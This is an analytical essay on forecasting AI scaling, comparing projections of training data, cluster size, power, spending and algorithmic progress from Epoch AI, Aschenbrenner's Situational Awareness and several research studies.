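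The simplest way to stretch limited data is to train on it several times. The top of Epoch AI's range depends heavily on this repetition. Epoch starts with 6 quadrillion tokens of text, images and video, doubles them for growth by 2030, discards 80% for quality, and counts the rest ten times, which gives roughly 20 quadrillion tokens. Without the repetition, the compute limit would be a hundred times lower. Counting ten passes as ten times the data seems generous, since a model presumably learns less from each pass.

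Images, video and audio could add substantially to the supply of training data. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens per image or second of video, these amount to about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. But the plausible values run from 2 to 290 tokens per image, and it is unclear how much images help a model reason. Audio would add perhaps 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

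The remaining option is synthetic data, which AI models generate. It works best where checking an answer is easier than producing one. For example, a developer can have a model write many programs, test each one, and train only on those that pass. Epoch AI estimated how much compute synthetic data would require for a new model trained with ten times the compute of the model that generates its data. If the older model uses ten times as much compute on each answer by reasoning step by step, its answers are about as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating the dataset then takes about as much compute as training the new model on it, so the total roughly doubles.

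A factor of two is a small problem compared with running out of data. But Epoch AI called the estimate very speculative and left synthetic data out of its ranges. Models can get worse if they train too heavily on their own output, and imperfect checking limits how much extra compute improves the data.

Since 2024 the evidence for synthetic data has become stronger, at least for some subjects. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which uses the same principle and works well for mathematics and programming. It's less clear what replaces human text in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically.

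### Latency

Latency limits how much training fits into a given time, however many chips a developer has. Data has to pass through a model's layers in order and then back again, and the chips have to exchange results at each step. Epoch AI put the minimum delay at about 110 microseconds per layer when all the chips are in one server. Developers process many tokens together in a batch so that the tokens share this delay. But batches have to run one after another, and beyond a certain size, larger batches barely speed up learning.

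Latency would limit a nine-month training run to about 6e31 FLOP, assuming batches of 60 million tokens (GPT-4's rumoured size) and a delay of 120 microseconds per layer. Communication between servers raises the delay to about 400 microseconds and lowers the limit to 7e30 FLOP. Better network layouts or larger batches could raise the limit. GPT-6 Astra used less than 1/3,000 of the training compute at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for this limit, so latency is unlikely to constrain training runs this decade.

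### The trillion-dollar cluster

Aschenbrenner approached the same question from the demand side in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022, which he put at about 10,000 H100-equivalents and $500 million. Growth of half an order of magnitude a year makes the largest training cluster ten times bigger every two years. He assumed a constant 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so power also grows tenfold.

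Cost grows more slowly than compute because chips get cheaper. At the price paid for GPT-4's cluster, one 10,000 times the size would cost $5 trillion. Aschenbrenner assumed that performance per dollar would improve by 35% a year, which over the six years from 2024 to 2030 lowers the cost to about $800 billion. This is close to his figure of over $1 trillion, given that he expected new power plants to add to the total.

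| Year | Aschenbrenner's largest cluster | His cost | Largest known site by computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 100 MW | Billions | Colossus 1: 100,000, 139 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million, 1 GW | Tens of billions | Colossus 2: 1.5 million, 0.95 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million, 10 GW | Hundreds of billions | Meta's Hyperion: 3.7 million, about 1.7 GW (expected in January) |
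| 2030 | 100 million, 100 GW | Over $1 trillion | None under construction |

The figures for 2024 and 2026 are very accurate for rough estimates, but the 2028 figure looks too high. Hyperion, in Louisiana, would have a little over a third of the computing capacity estimated for 2028 and a sixth of the electrical power. Fairwater Wisconsin could have around 5 million H100-equivalents a few months later if its chips are as efficient as Hyperion's. Epoch AI finds that gigawatt-scale sites take about two years to build, so a site with 10 million H100-equivalents that opened by the end of 2028 would probably have to be under construction already.

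Scoring the table against whole sites is also a problem, because Aschenbrenner was describing clusters for training a single model, and several companies can share a site. Epoch AI, for example, lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 Blackwell chips equal only about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so on this stricter reading the industry is about a year late. The 400,000 chips planned for Astra's successor would equal about 1 million H100-equivalents if they are also Blackwells.

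Aschenbrenner's forecast for total spending has been too low, if anything. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, doubling every year to $8 trillion in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), annualised capital expenditure on AI was already set to approach $1 trillion in 2026. But the money is going into many large sites rather than one enormous cluster.

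### Why another projection needs a tenth of the power

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers and extrapolated the growth of the largest to June 2030. The leading system would then need 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware, compared with the 100 GW and $1 trillion that Aschenbrenner projects.

| In 2030 | Aschenbrenner | Pilz and colleagues | Ratio |
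|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 100 million | 20 million | 5 |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1 kW | 0.45 kW | 2.2 |
| Total power | 100 GW | 9 GW | 11 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| Total cost | $1 trillion | $200 billion | 5 |

Almost all of the gap in computing comes from the growth rate. Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus 1, which had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and Aschenbrenner's projection for that date is nearly the same. From there he projects growth of 3.2× a year and they project 2.5×. Over a little more than five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 3.4. Rounding and slightly different end dates account for the rest.

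The gap in power is larger because Aschenbrenner kept energy per unit of computing constant. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading systems had improved 1.34× a year. They projected power separately, from its growth of 2× a year, but their projection still implies that each H100-equivalent would use less than a third of the power it used in Colossus 1. Aschenbrenner did say that if chips became unexpectedly efficient, companies would use the same power for more computing. In that case his 100 GW would be a forecast of how much electricity the industry can obtain, and that forecast is much harder to defend than the forecast of computing.

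Cost per unit is the same in both projections, so the fivefold difference in price comes entirely from size. The $200 billion figure slightly understates the cost in this comparison because it covers only hardware. Pilz and colleagues estimate that buildings and other facilities would cost another $90 billion.

So far, computing power has grown faster than they projected. They expected the leading system to reach 1 million H100-equivalents in June 2027, but Colossus 2 passed that mark in 2026. Their power projection was closer. They projected 2 GW for June 2028, and the largest planned site will have 2.26 GW. Hyperion should use only about 0.45 kW per H100-equivalent in early 2028, a level they projected for 2030. If efficiency then kept improving 1.34× a year, even a cluster of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 would need less than 20 GW. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 100 GW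 for one cluster therefore seems too high, even if he turns out to be right about its computing power.

### How long leading companies can outgrow the industry

These limits on a single run don't show how fast a company's total computing can grow. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, May 2026), Josh You argues that the leading companies have been growing by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that this can't last.

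OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 GW of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing grew about 4× a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. The world's stock of AI computing only tripled in 2025. If one company's computing grows 4× a year while the total grows 3×, the company's share rises by a third each year:

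share after t years = starting share × (4/3)ᵗ

OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, their share would double in about two and a half years and exceed 80% in five. It would soon pass 100%, which is impossible, so either their computing must grow more slowly or the world's must grow faster. The limit would come sooner if other leading developers grew as fast. The five developers with the most computing probably had just under half of the total, so they could all grow at this rate for less than three years.

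Once the leading AI companies use nearly all of the world's AI computing, theirs can grow 4× a year only if the world's total does too. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so spending would have to grow about 3× a year. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49%, it would still have to grow 2.7×. Josh You says more cautiously that capital expenditure would have to more than double each year. If spending started at $1 trillion in 2027 and grew 2.7× a year, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of today's world output. Spending could reach that level only if AI had already transformed the economy.

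Newer figures suggest that the two leaders could reach the limit of total computing capacity sooner. New capacity is growing 2.5× a year. If growth in the total stock slows to that rate while the leaders' compute keeps growing 4× a year, a starting share of 20% would reach 100% in three and a half years instead of more than five. The leaders are not slowing down. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

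The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it applies to a company's whole supply of computing, and training runs can grow somewhat faster than that supply by taking a larger share of it. GPT-6 Astra's chips amounted to about 15% of the computing OpenAI had when the run began. A company could put several times that share into its next model, but it could make that jump only once, and it would have less computing left for experiments and customers. Customers' needs are now a serious constraint. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and Josh You reports that chip rental prices had already risen about 30% that year.

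Even if spending on chips stayed at its 2026 level, with each dollar buying 49% more computing every year, the total sold would rise from about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to about 450 million at the end of 2030. A 2e29 run needs 20 million, less than 5% of the 2030 total, and OpenAI alone had 10 to 15% of the world's computing at the end of 2025. The headroom argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that growth of 4× or 5× a year will continue into the 2030s, but a weak reason to doubt a 2e29 run around 2030.

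### Who pays

Most of the capital expenditure comes from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI found from regulatory filings that their capital expenditure was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing 23%. On these trends, their combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already overtaken its cash flow by the first quarter, while Microsoft's would not do so until 2028.

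According to The Next Web (2026), Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion over twelve months.

These companies can keep spending after their free cash flow runs out, because they can borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon has sold bonds. All five companies are profitable, and a summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes financing as unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, based on a study of Anthropic. But the companies will depend more on outside investors, who can change their minds much faster than a company can cancel a half-built data centre.

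If spending kept growing 70% a year from $1 trillion in 2026, it would exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which matches Aschenbrenner's forecast. He defended such sums with historical precedents, including British railway investment in the 1840s, which totaled about 40% of a year's national output over the decade. By his figures, the same share of US output would be about $11 trillion over ten years. Spending $8 trillion in one year would go far beyond that, and his other large precedents are wartime borrowing and China's investment in its entire economy. His figure of $1 trillion a year is much easier to defend.

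Whether investors keep paying depends largely on revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Josh You thinks tripling in a quarter is almost certainly unsustainable, but it gave Anthropic the means to rent far more computing power. OpenAI's growth has been less steady. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

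Aschenbrenner extrapolated from OpenAI's early revenue, which was doubling every six months, to suggest that a large technology company could reach $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. OpenAI has reached about half that, somewhat later. This is still very fast growth, but sales of this size cannot justify investment of $1 trillion a year unless they keep multiplying or other uses of the chips earn a great deal.

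### Spreading runs out and building faster

Companies that can't get enough power in one place can divide a training run among several sites. Each site processes part of a batch of data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites then combine their results before starting the next batch. Epoch AI calculated that over an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre around the United States, light would need only 110 milliseconds per batch for the necessary round trips. At that rate, a 300-day run would have time for about 240 million batches, enough for 6e31 FLOP.

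The amount of data to exchange is a tighter limit. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, a single high-end network switch from 2024 would take about 5 seconds to transfer the data for each batch, which limits the training run to 3e28 FLOP. But companies can install many switches and more fibre in parallel, at a small cost compared with that of the chips, and Epoch AI expected links good enough for training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP by 2030.

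OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, which shows that splitting a training run across clusters can work. Linking whole campuses remains uncommon, and as of June 2026 Epoch AI knew of it only for training runs below the frontier. Linking campuses would make a power shortage at any one site much less important, but it would not relieve a grid-wide power shortage or increase the supply of chips and money.

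Another option is to build power plants faster. Aschenbrenner argued that American natural gas could supply even his 100 GW cluster. He calculated that it would take about $100 billion of power plants and about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could complete in less than a year. The US has built gas plants quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of capacity between 2000 and 2010. But extracting the gas is easier than delivering it. Epoch AI cites the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, who sees pipelines as a potential obstacle and thinks renewable energy may be more practical.

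The cost of electricity should not stop companies from trying to scale up AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that electricity would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, even if AI developers had to pay for all the new power plants themselves.

### Local opposition

Aschenbrenner calls the barriers to building in the United States "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments, permits and environmental reviews. Pilz and colleagues list local opposition as another possible obstacle to a 9 GW site. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*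 (2026). Opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

A company that loses one of these local votes can look for another town, but that takes time, and a gigawatt-scale site already needs about two years of construction. Rejections in 2026 are therefore likely to reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and 2029, when the largest sites would have to grow fastest to keep up with Aschenbrenner's table. They also give companies a reason to use several smaller sites or build abroad. The OpenAI campus under construction in the United Arab Emirates should have 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than any site has today.

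## How fast algorithms improve

Developers can also get a better model out of the same chips by improving their methods. Forecasters multiply this gain by the growth in training compute to get the growth in effective compute. If compute grows 5× a year and better methods are worth another 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year. Outsiders can count chips, but they have to use models' performance to estimate the gain from better methods. Published estimates of that gain run from about 1.3× to 60× a year, partly because they measure different things.

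### The compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match an old method's performance. If the old method takes 1e22 FLOP to reach a given score and the new one takes 1e21, the gain is 10. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that a model trained with the new method and C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as one trained with the old method and C FLOP.

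Most estimates replace this function with a single number. This assumes that an improvement worth 2× on a small model is also worth 2× on the largest one, so researchers can measure it on small models using little compute. A single number also lets forecasters treat compute and algorithms as separate trends and add their slopes on a logarithmic scale. Estimates built from individual improvements usually also assume that the gains multiply, so 2× and 3× together make 6×.

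Scaling laws show when the gain really is constant. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it falls towards a floor as compute grows. In many experiments, the distance from the floor follows a power law. If that distance is p × C⁻ᵃ for the old method and q × C⁻ᵇ for the new one, setting the two equal gives

f(C) = (p/q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

When a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. When b is larger, loss falls faster with compute under the new method, so the gain grows as models get bigger.

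### A halving every eight months

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. About 231 of these had everything the analysis needed, which was a publication date, the model's size, the amount of training data, and its loss on one of three standard collections of text. They then fitted an extended version of the Chinchilla scaling law:

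loss = E + P / (N × e^(nt))^α + Q / (D × e^(dt))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, t the time in years since a reference date, and E the floor on loss. P, Q, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. The additions are n and d, the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. In this formula, a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more data. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at rate n + d, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

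The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and tested each on models they had left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E, which the data were too noisy to estimate precisely. It gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year, with an interval of about 1.8× to 6.3×. People usually round it to 3×, which is close to the half an OOM a year that Aschenbrenner adds for algorithms.

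Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient, while the compute in training runs grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues were cautious about the efficiency figure. Their data show no gain of even 10,000×, and they warned that some innovations might bring large benefits only in large models. Better algorithms and bigger models also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also can't distinguish algorithms that make better use of data from improvements in data quality.

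### Do companies with better algorithms use less data?

The formula assumes that every developer has the same algorithms in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption could badly distort the result, because companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

Suppose one company's algorithms are so good that it can lead the market with a modest dataset, while a rival needs a huge dataset to compete. Anyone comparing the two models without knowing about the algorithms would conclude that extra data hardly helps. The regression would underestimate the benefit of data and attribute too much of the improvement over time to algorithms. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the error is reversed. Whitfill thinks either pattern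 is possible.

The error could be large. β, the exponent for data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the regression. Because the method divides by β to get the rate of progress, Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that the rate is about nine times too high. In a simulation with the real dataset sizes and dates, and true progress of 45% a year, the regression gave 93% when better algorithms went with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they went with larger ones (+0.5).

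The objection to the method is convincing, but the factor of nine seems much too large. Whitfill notes that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their data. If the factor applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be over six years instead of eight months, and the compute needed to match GPT-2 would have only slightly more than halved between 2019 and 2026.

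*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a halving about every nine months. Nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open training program, provides a rougher check. A model trained with it for $73 matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 600. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) splits this fall into guesses of 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning algorithms, and 2.5× from code that uses the hardware more efficiently. Excluding cheaper hardware, the cost fell by a factor of 100 in seven years, a halving about every 13 months.

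The compute needed for a fixed result falls quickly, but if the split is even roughly right, improvements to the learning algorithm itself account for only a small part of the fall.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced the 22,000× gain. They took a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

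Most of the components made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order gave a gain of 1.44×, a newer activation function (the simple formula applied inside each layer) 1.17×, and the choice of learning-rate schedule less than 1.05×. The two largest individual gains, from normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range) and the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters), were each below 2×.

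The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The researchers compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that language researchers mostly used before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The separate gains, including the switch of network, multiply to 21.7×, but the modern model was only 7.9× more efficient. For four changes made after 2017, multiplying predicted a gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was 1.33×. This is probably because components work best with others from the same period, so an old component does more harm in a modern model than it did in an old one. Multiplying the results of such tests therefore gives an estimate that is too high.

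Even after adding estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenizers (which split text into tokens) and mixtures of experts, the total at small scale stayed below 100×. To look for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times less to get within 2.5. The scaling-law exponents were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

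The other gain that grows with scale comes from the Chinchilla rule, which keeps data in proportion to model size. An earlier rule, from 2020, was to spend most extra compute on larger models. The choice between them hardly matters for the small models used to derive the earlier rule, but it matters more as compute grows. By the study's formula, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule is 3.7× at 1.3e22 FLOP, the level the study uses for notable models in 2023, and about 60× at GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP.

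At the 2023 level, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share on a log scale | Grows with scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| Other changes, including mixtures of experts | 2.6× | 12% | No |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% | |

The shares are on a log scale because the gains multiply. Together, the two changes that grow with scale account for 88%. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000×, and the researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in their extrapolation could explain the difference. They compare their annual rate of 2.1× with 2.8× in the earlier estimate, but this exaggerates the gap because they spread their own total over eleven years. Spreading the 22,000× over the same period gives 2.5× a year.

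The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the researchers extended the curves by around five OOMs of compute. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction and kept the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Better tuning of the LSTM might also have narrowed the gap, since researchers in general have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than Transformers. The share from scale-dependent changes is more robust than the total and stayed above half in these tests.

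The study also did not directly test data selection, mixtures of experts or tokenizers, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models. It is good evidence that efficiency gains can depend on scale, but it can't show how strongly gains from the newest methods depend on it.

### Compared with what?

If gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built the same way but with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, so the annual rate of progress measured against it is zero. Nothing new is invented in either case, and the gap with the LSTM widens only because the models grow.

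Forecasts that start from GPT-2 or GPT-4 should not count the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, because both models were already Transformers. Without that switch, the reconstructed gains come to 3.7 × 2.6, or about 10×, by 2023. That is less than 1.5× a year over the six years since the Transformer appeared, whereas 3× a year would have produced more than 700×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the Transformer itself, probably gave less than 10× from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. However, it relies heavily on the same study, so it adds little independent evidence. Neither figure includes gains from better data.

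The essay also warns against counting the same improvement twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, a switch to new chips lowers that to 40%, and engineers then restore it to 60%. The engineers might reasonably call this a 1.5× efficiency gain. But an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and a typical share of peak speed has already counted that gain. This may be one reason people inside AI companies give high figures. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency gains were about 4× a year.

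### Prices and benchmark scores

Several later estimates use prices or test scores instead of loss. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on different models between April 2024 and late 2025. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. This matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but use many more tokens.

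The price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. Part of that could come from competition between sellers cutting profit margins. Margins should be thin on models that anyone can download and run, and for those models the price fell about 3× a year after adjusting for falling hardware prices.

That matches the usual figure for training, but the agreement is mostly a coincidence, because the price study measures the cost of running a finished model. A developer can lower that cost without any gain in training efficiency by spending more to train a smaller model. The rate also varied with the models' scores. On a test of difficult science questions, prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7 for the lowest.

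Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale and related it to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. The researchers estimated k = 0.168 from families of Llama models. Meta had trained each family at several sizes with the same methods, so differences in algorithms could not distort the comparison. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

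This avoids part of Whitfill's problem but relies on very little data, since each Llama family contains only four models. The original Llama family gives 5× a year, Llama 2 gives 4×, and Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical uncertainty included, the results range from 1× to 50×. Estimating k from all models with known compute instead lowered the rate to around 3×, but better algorithms in the larger, newer models probably made compute look more useful than it was. The formula also assumes that k never changes, which rules out scale dependence.

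### Catching up with an old model

The highest estimates measure how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher used a common index of benchmark scores. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the required compute fell. Between 2023 and 2025, it fell by a median of 16× a year across scores, and by about 60× in an average that gave more weight to scores with better data.

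The individual lines give rates from 2× to about 30,000× a year. One unusually inefficient model can make all later progress look much faster than it was. Ho and colleagues give an extreme example from their own data. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Continued for a year, that rate would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Scher doesn't rely on the averages alone, and gives an overall estimate for catching up of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

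Results like these also depend on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed to classify images with 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. At 88% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, it halved every 0.67 months. The rate soon after a new record may be fast partly because the record-setting model used more compute than necessary.

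A more basic problem is that matching an old model and building a better one are different tasks. A developer trying to catch up knows that the result is possible and can often use the stronger model to generate training data, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a language model called BERT while taking about 3% of the compute used to train it. By the catch-up measure, that is a gain of more than 30×. But distillation didn't reduce the compute needed to train BERT, which had to come first, so the total was about 103% of the original.

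The company with the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from, so its next model depends more on how much capability a training run of a given size gains each year. Ho and colleagues estimated this gain separately from the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Among models of similar capability, the required compute fell by a median of about 10× a year. Among models trained with similar compute, capability rose by a median of about 0.4 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the most capable models overall. They considered both results unreliable because they had so little data. If gains were the same at every scale and nobody used distillation, one number would describe both catching up and moving ahead. In practice, a catch-up rate of 20× or 60× is more useful for predicting how soon a capability will spread to companies with smaller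 budgets.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | Training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, scaling experiments | 2.1× | The same, rebuilt from individual innovations and compared with an LSTM |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price study | About 3× | Cost of running a model with a given score, after hardware |
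| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) | Training compute for a given overall capability |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Least training compute that matches an earlier model |

The 2.7× and 6× estimates come closest to measuring the algorithmic progress relevant to projecting the largest models. The 2.7× estimate leaves out post-training, and the 6× estimate includes only some of it. A central range of 3× to 6× a year therefore seems reasonable, though the evidence doesn't rule out 2× or 10×.

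### What slower compute growth would do

A forecaster who treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent can project a slowdown in one without changing the forecast for the other. That is a mistake if some algorithmic gains appear only when models get bigger.

The 88% from the scaling experiments can't be used directly to calculate the effect, because a Transformer is better than an LSTM even at small scale. The 63% annual growth in the Transformer's advantage is more useful, but it assumes that compute grows 4.1× a year. If compute grows 5× a year, the same relationship implies that the advantage grows about 1.7× a year, which is half of a 3× annual gain on a log scale. The table shows how effective compute would then grow, with full independence and full dependence for comparison. In every case, algorithms contribute 3× a year while compute grows 5×.

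| Growth of training compute | Algorithms independent of compute | Half the gain depends on compute growth | All of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 15× | 15× | 15× |
| 3.6× a year | 10.8× | 9.7× | 8.6× |
| 2× a year | 6× | 4.4× | 3.2× |
| No growth | 3× | 1.7× | 1× |

The 3.6× row shows the slowdown expected when training runs stop getting longer. At that rate, half dependence would lower effective compute after four years by a factor of only 1.6 compared with independent trends. If compute growth fell to 2× a year, the factor would be 3.5, with effective compute rising about 370-fold under half dependence instead of 1,300-fold. Assuming independence would then be a substantial error, but the uncertainty about the basic rate of algorithmic progress is much larger. Over four years, a gain of 2× a year compounds to 16×, and 10× a year to 10,000×.

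Slower growth in compute could also delay the discovery of new methods. An innovation that helps only large models looks unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers may not notice it until someone runs a large one. Conversely, many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5. But researchers could respond to a compute shortage by looking for methods that work well at the scale they can afford. They had less reason to do so while the largest runs were growing several-fold every year.

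Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale dependence as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic progress without limiting compute would not work. Even if no one published or discovered a new method, companies could get more out of existing ones by building larger models. Scale dependence also means that well-funded companies benefit more from the same published idea than small ones do.

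### Epoch AI's reply

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study behind the eight-month figure, responded to these criticisms in Epoch AI's February 2026 guide, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho called Whitfill's objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Even so, the guide's best guess for progress is around 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, which is higher than the original estimate. The new estimate covers all of training, including the post-training that the 2024 study left out.

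Ho accepts that scale dependence explains part of the measured gain but thinks better data explain much of it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, the newer model's methods would be a million times more efficient, yet the two models' algorithms are not very different, and their training data differ much more. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for training models on tasks. If this is right, part of what is called "algorithmic progress" is better data.

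Ho also doubts how far the experiments generalize, since they cover such small models. (The guide discusses an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP and estimated a gain of over 20,000×.) Models had also recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods can't easily explain.

That last argument is the strongest. If efficiency gains had come mainly from larger training runs, progress should have slowed sharply in the two and a half years after GPT-4, when the training compute of the best models barely grew. Progress didn't slow sharply, so the last column of the table is almost certainly too pessimistic for recent methods.

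Better data still depend on compute, because developers need it to generate synthetic data with large models and to test which data work. Companies had increasing compute for this work even while the final training runs of their best models stayed small. Algorithms and data could therefore keep improving if the largest runs stopped growing, as long as companies had more compute for everything else. If their total compute also stopped growing, there would be much less reason to expect gains of 3× or more a year to continue.

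## From effective compute to capability

A forecaster who knows how fast effective compute will grow still has to say what a model will be able to do with it. The best-known attempt is the first essay of *Situational Awareness*. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Training compute grows by about 0.5 OOM a year, and better algorithms add about another 0.5.
2. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, effective compute rose by 4.5 to 6 OOMs, and the models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student.
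3. By the end of 2027, effective compute will rise by about 5 OOMs more, and a similar increase will bring a similar jump in ability.
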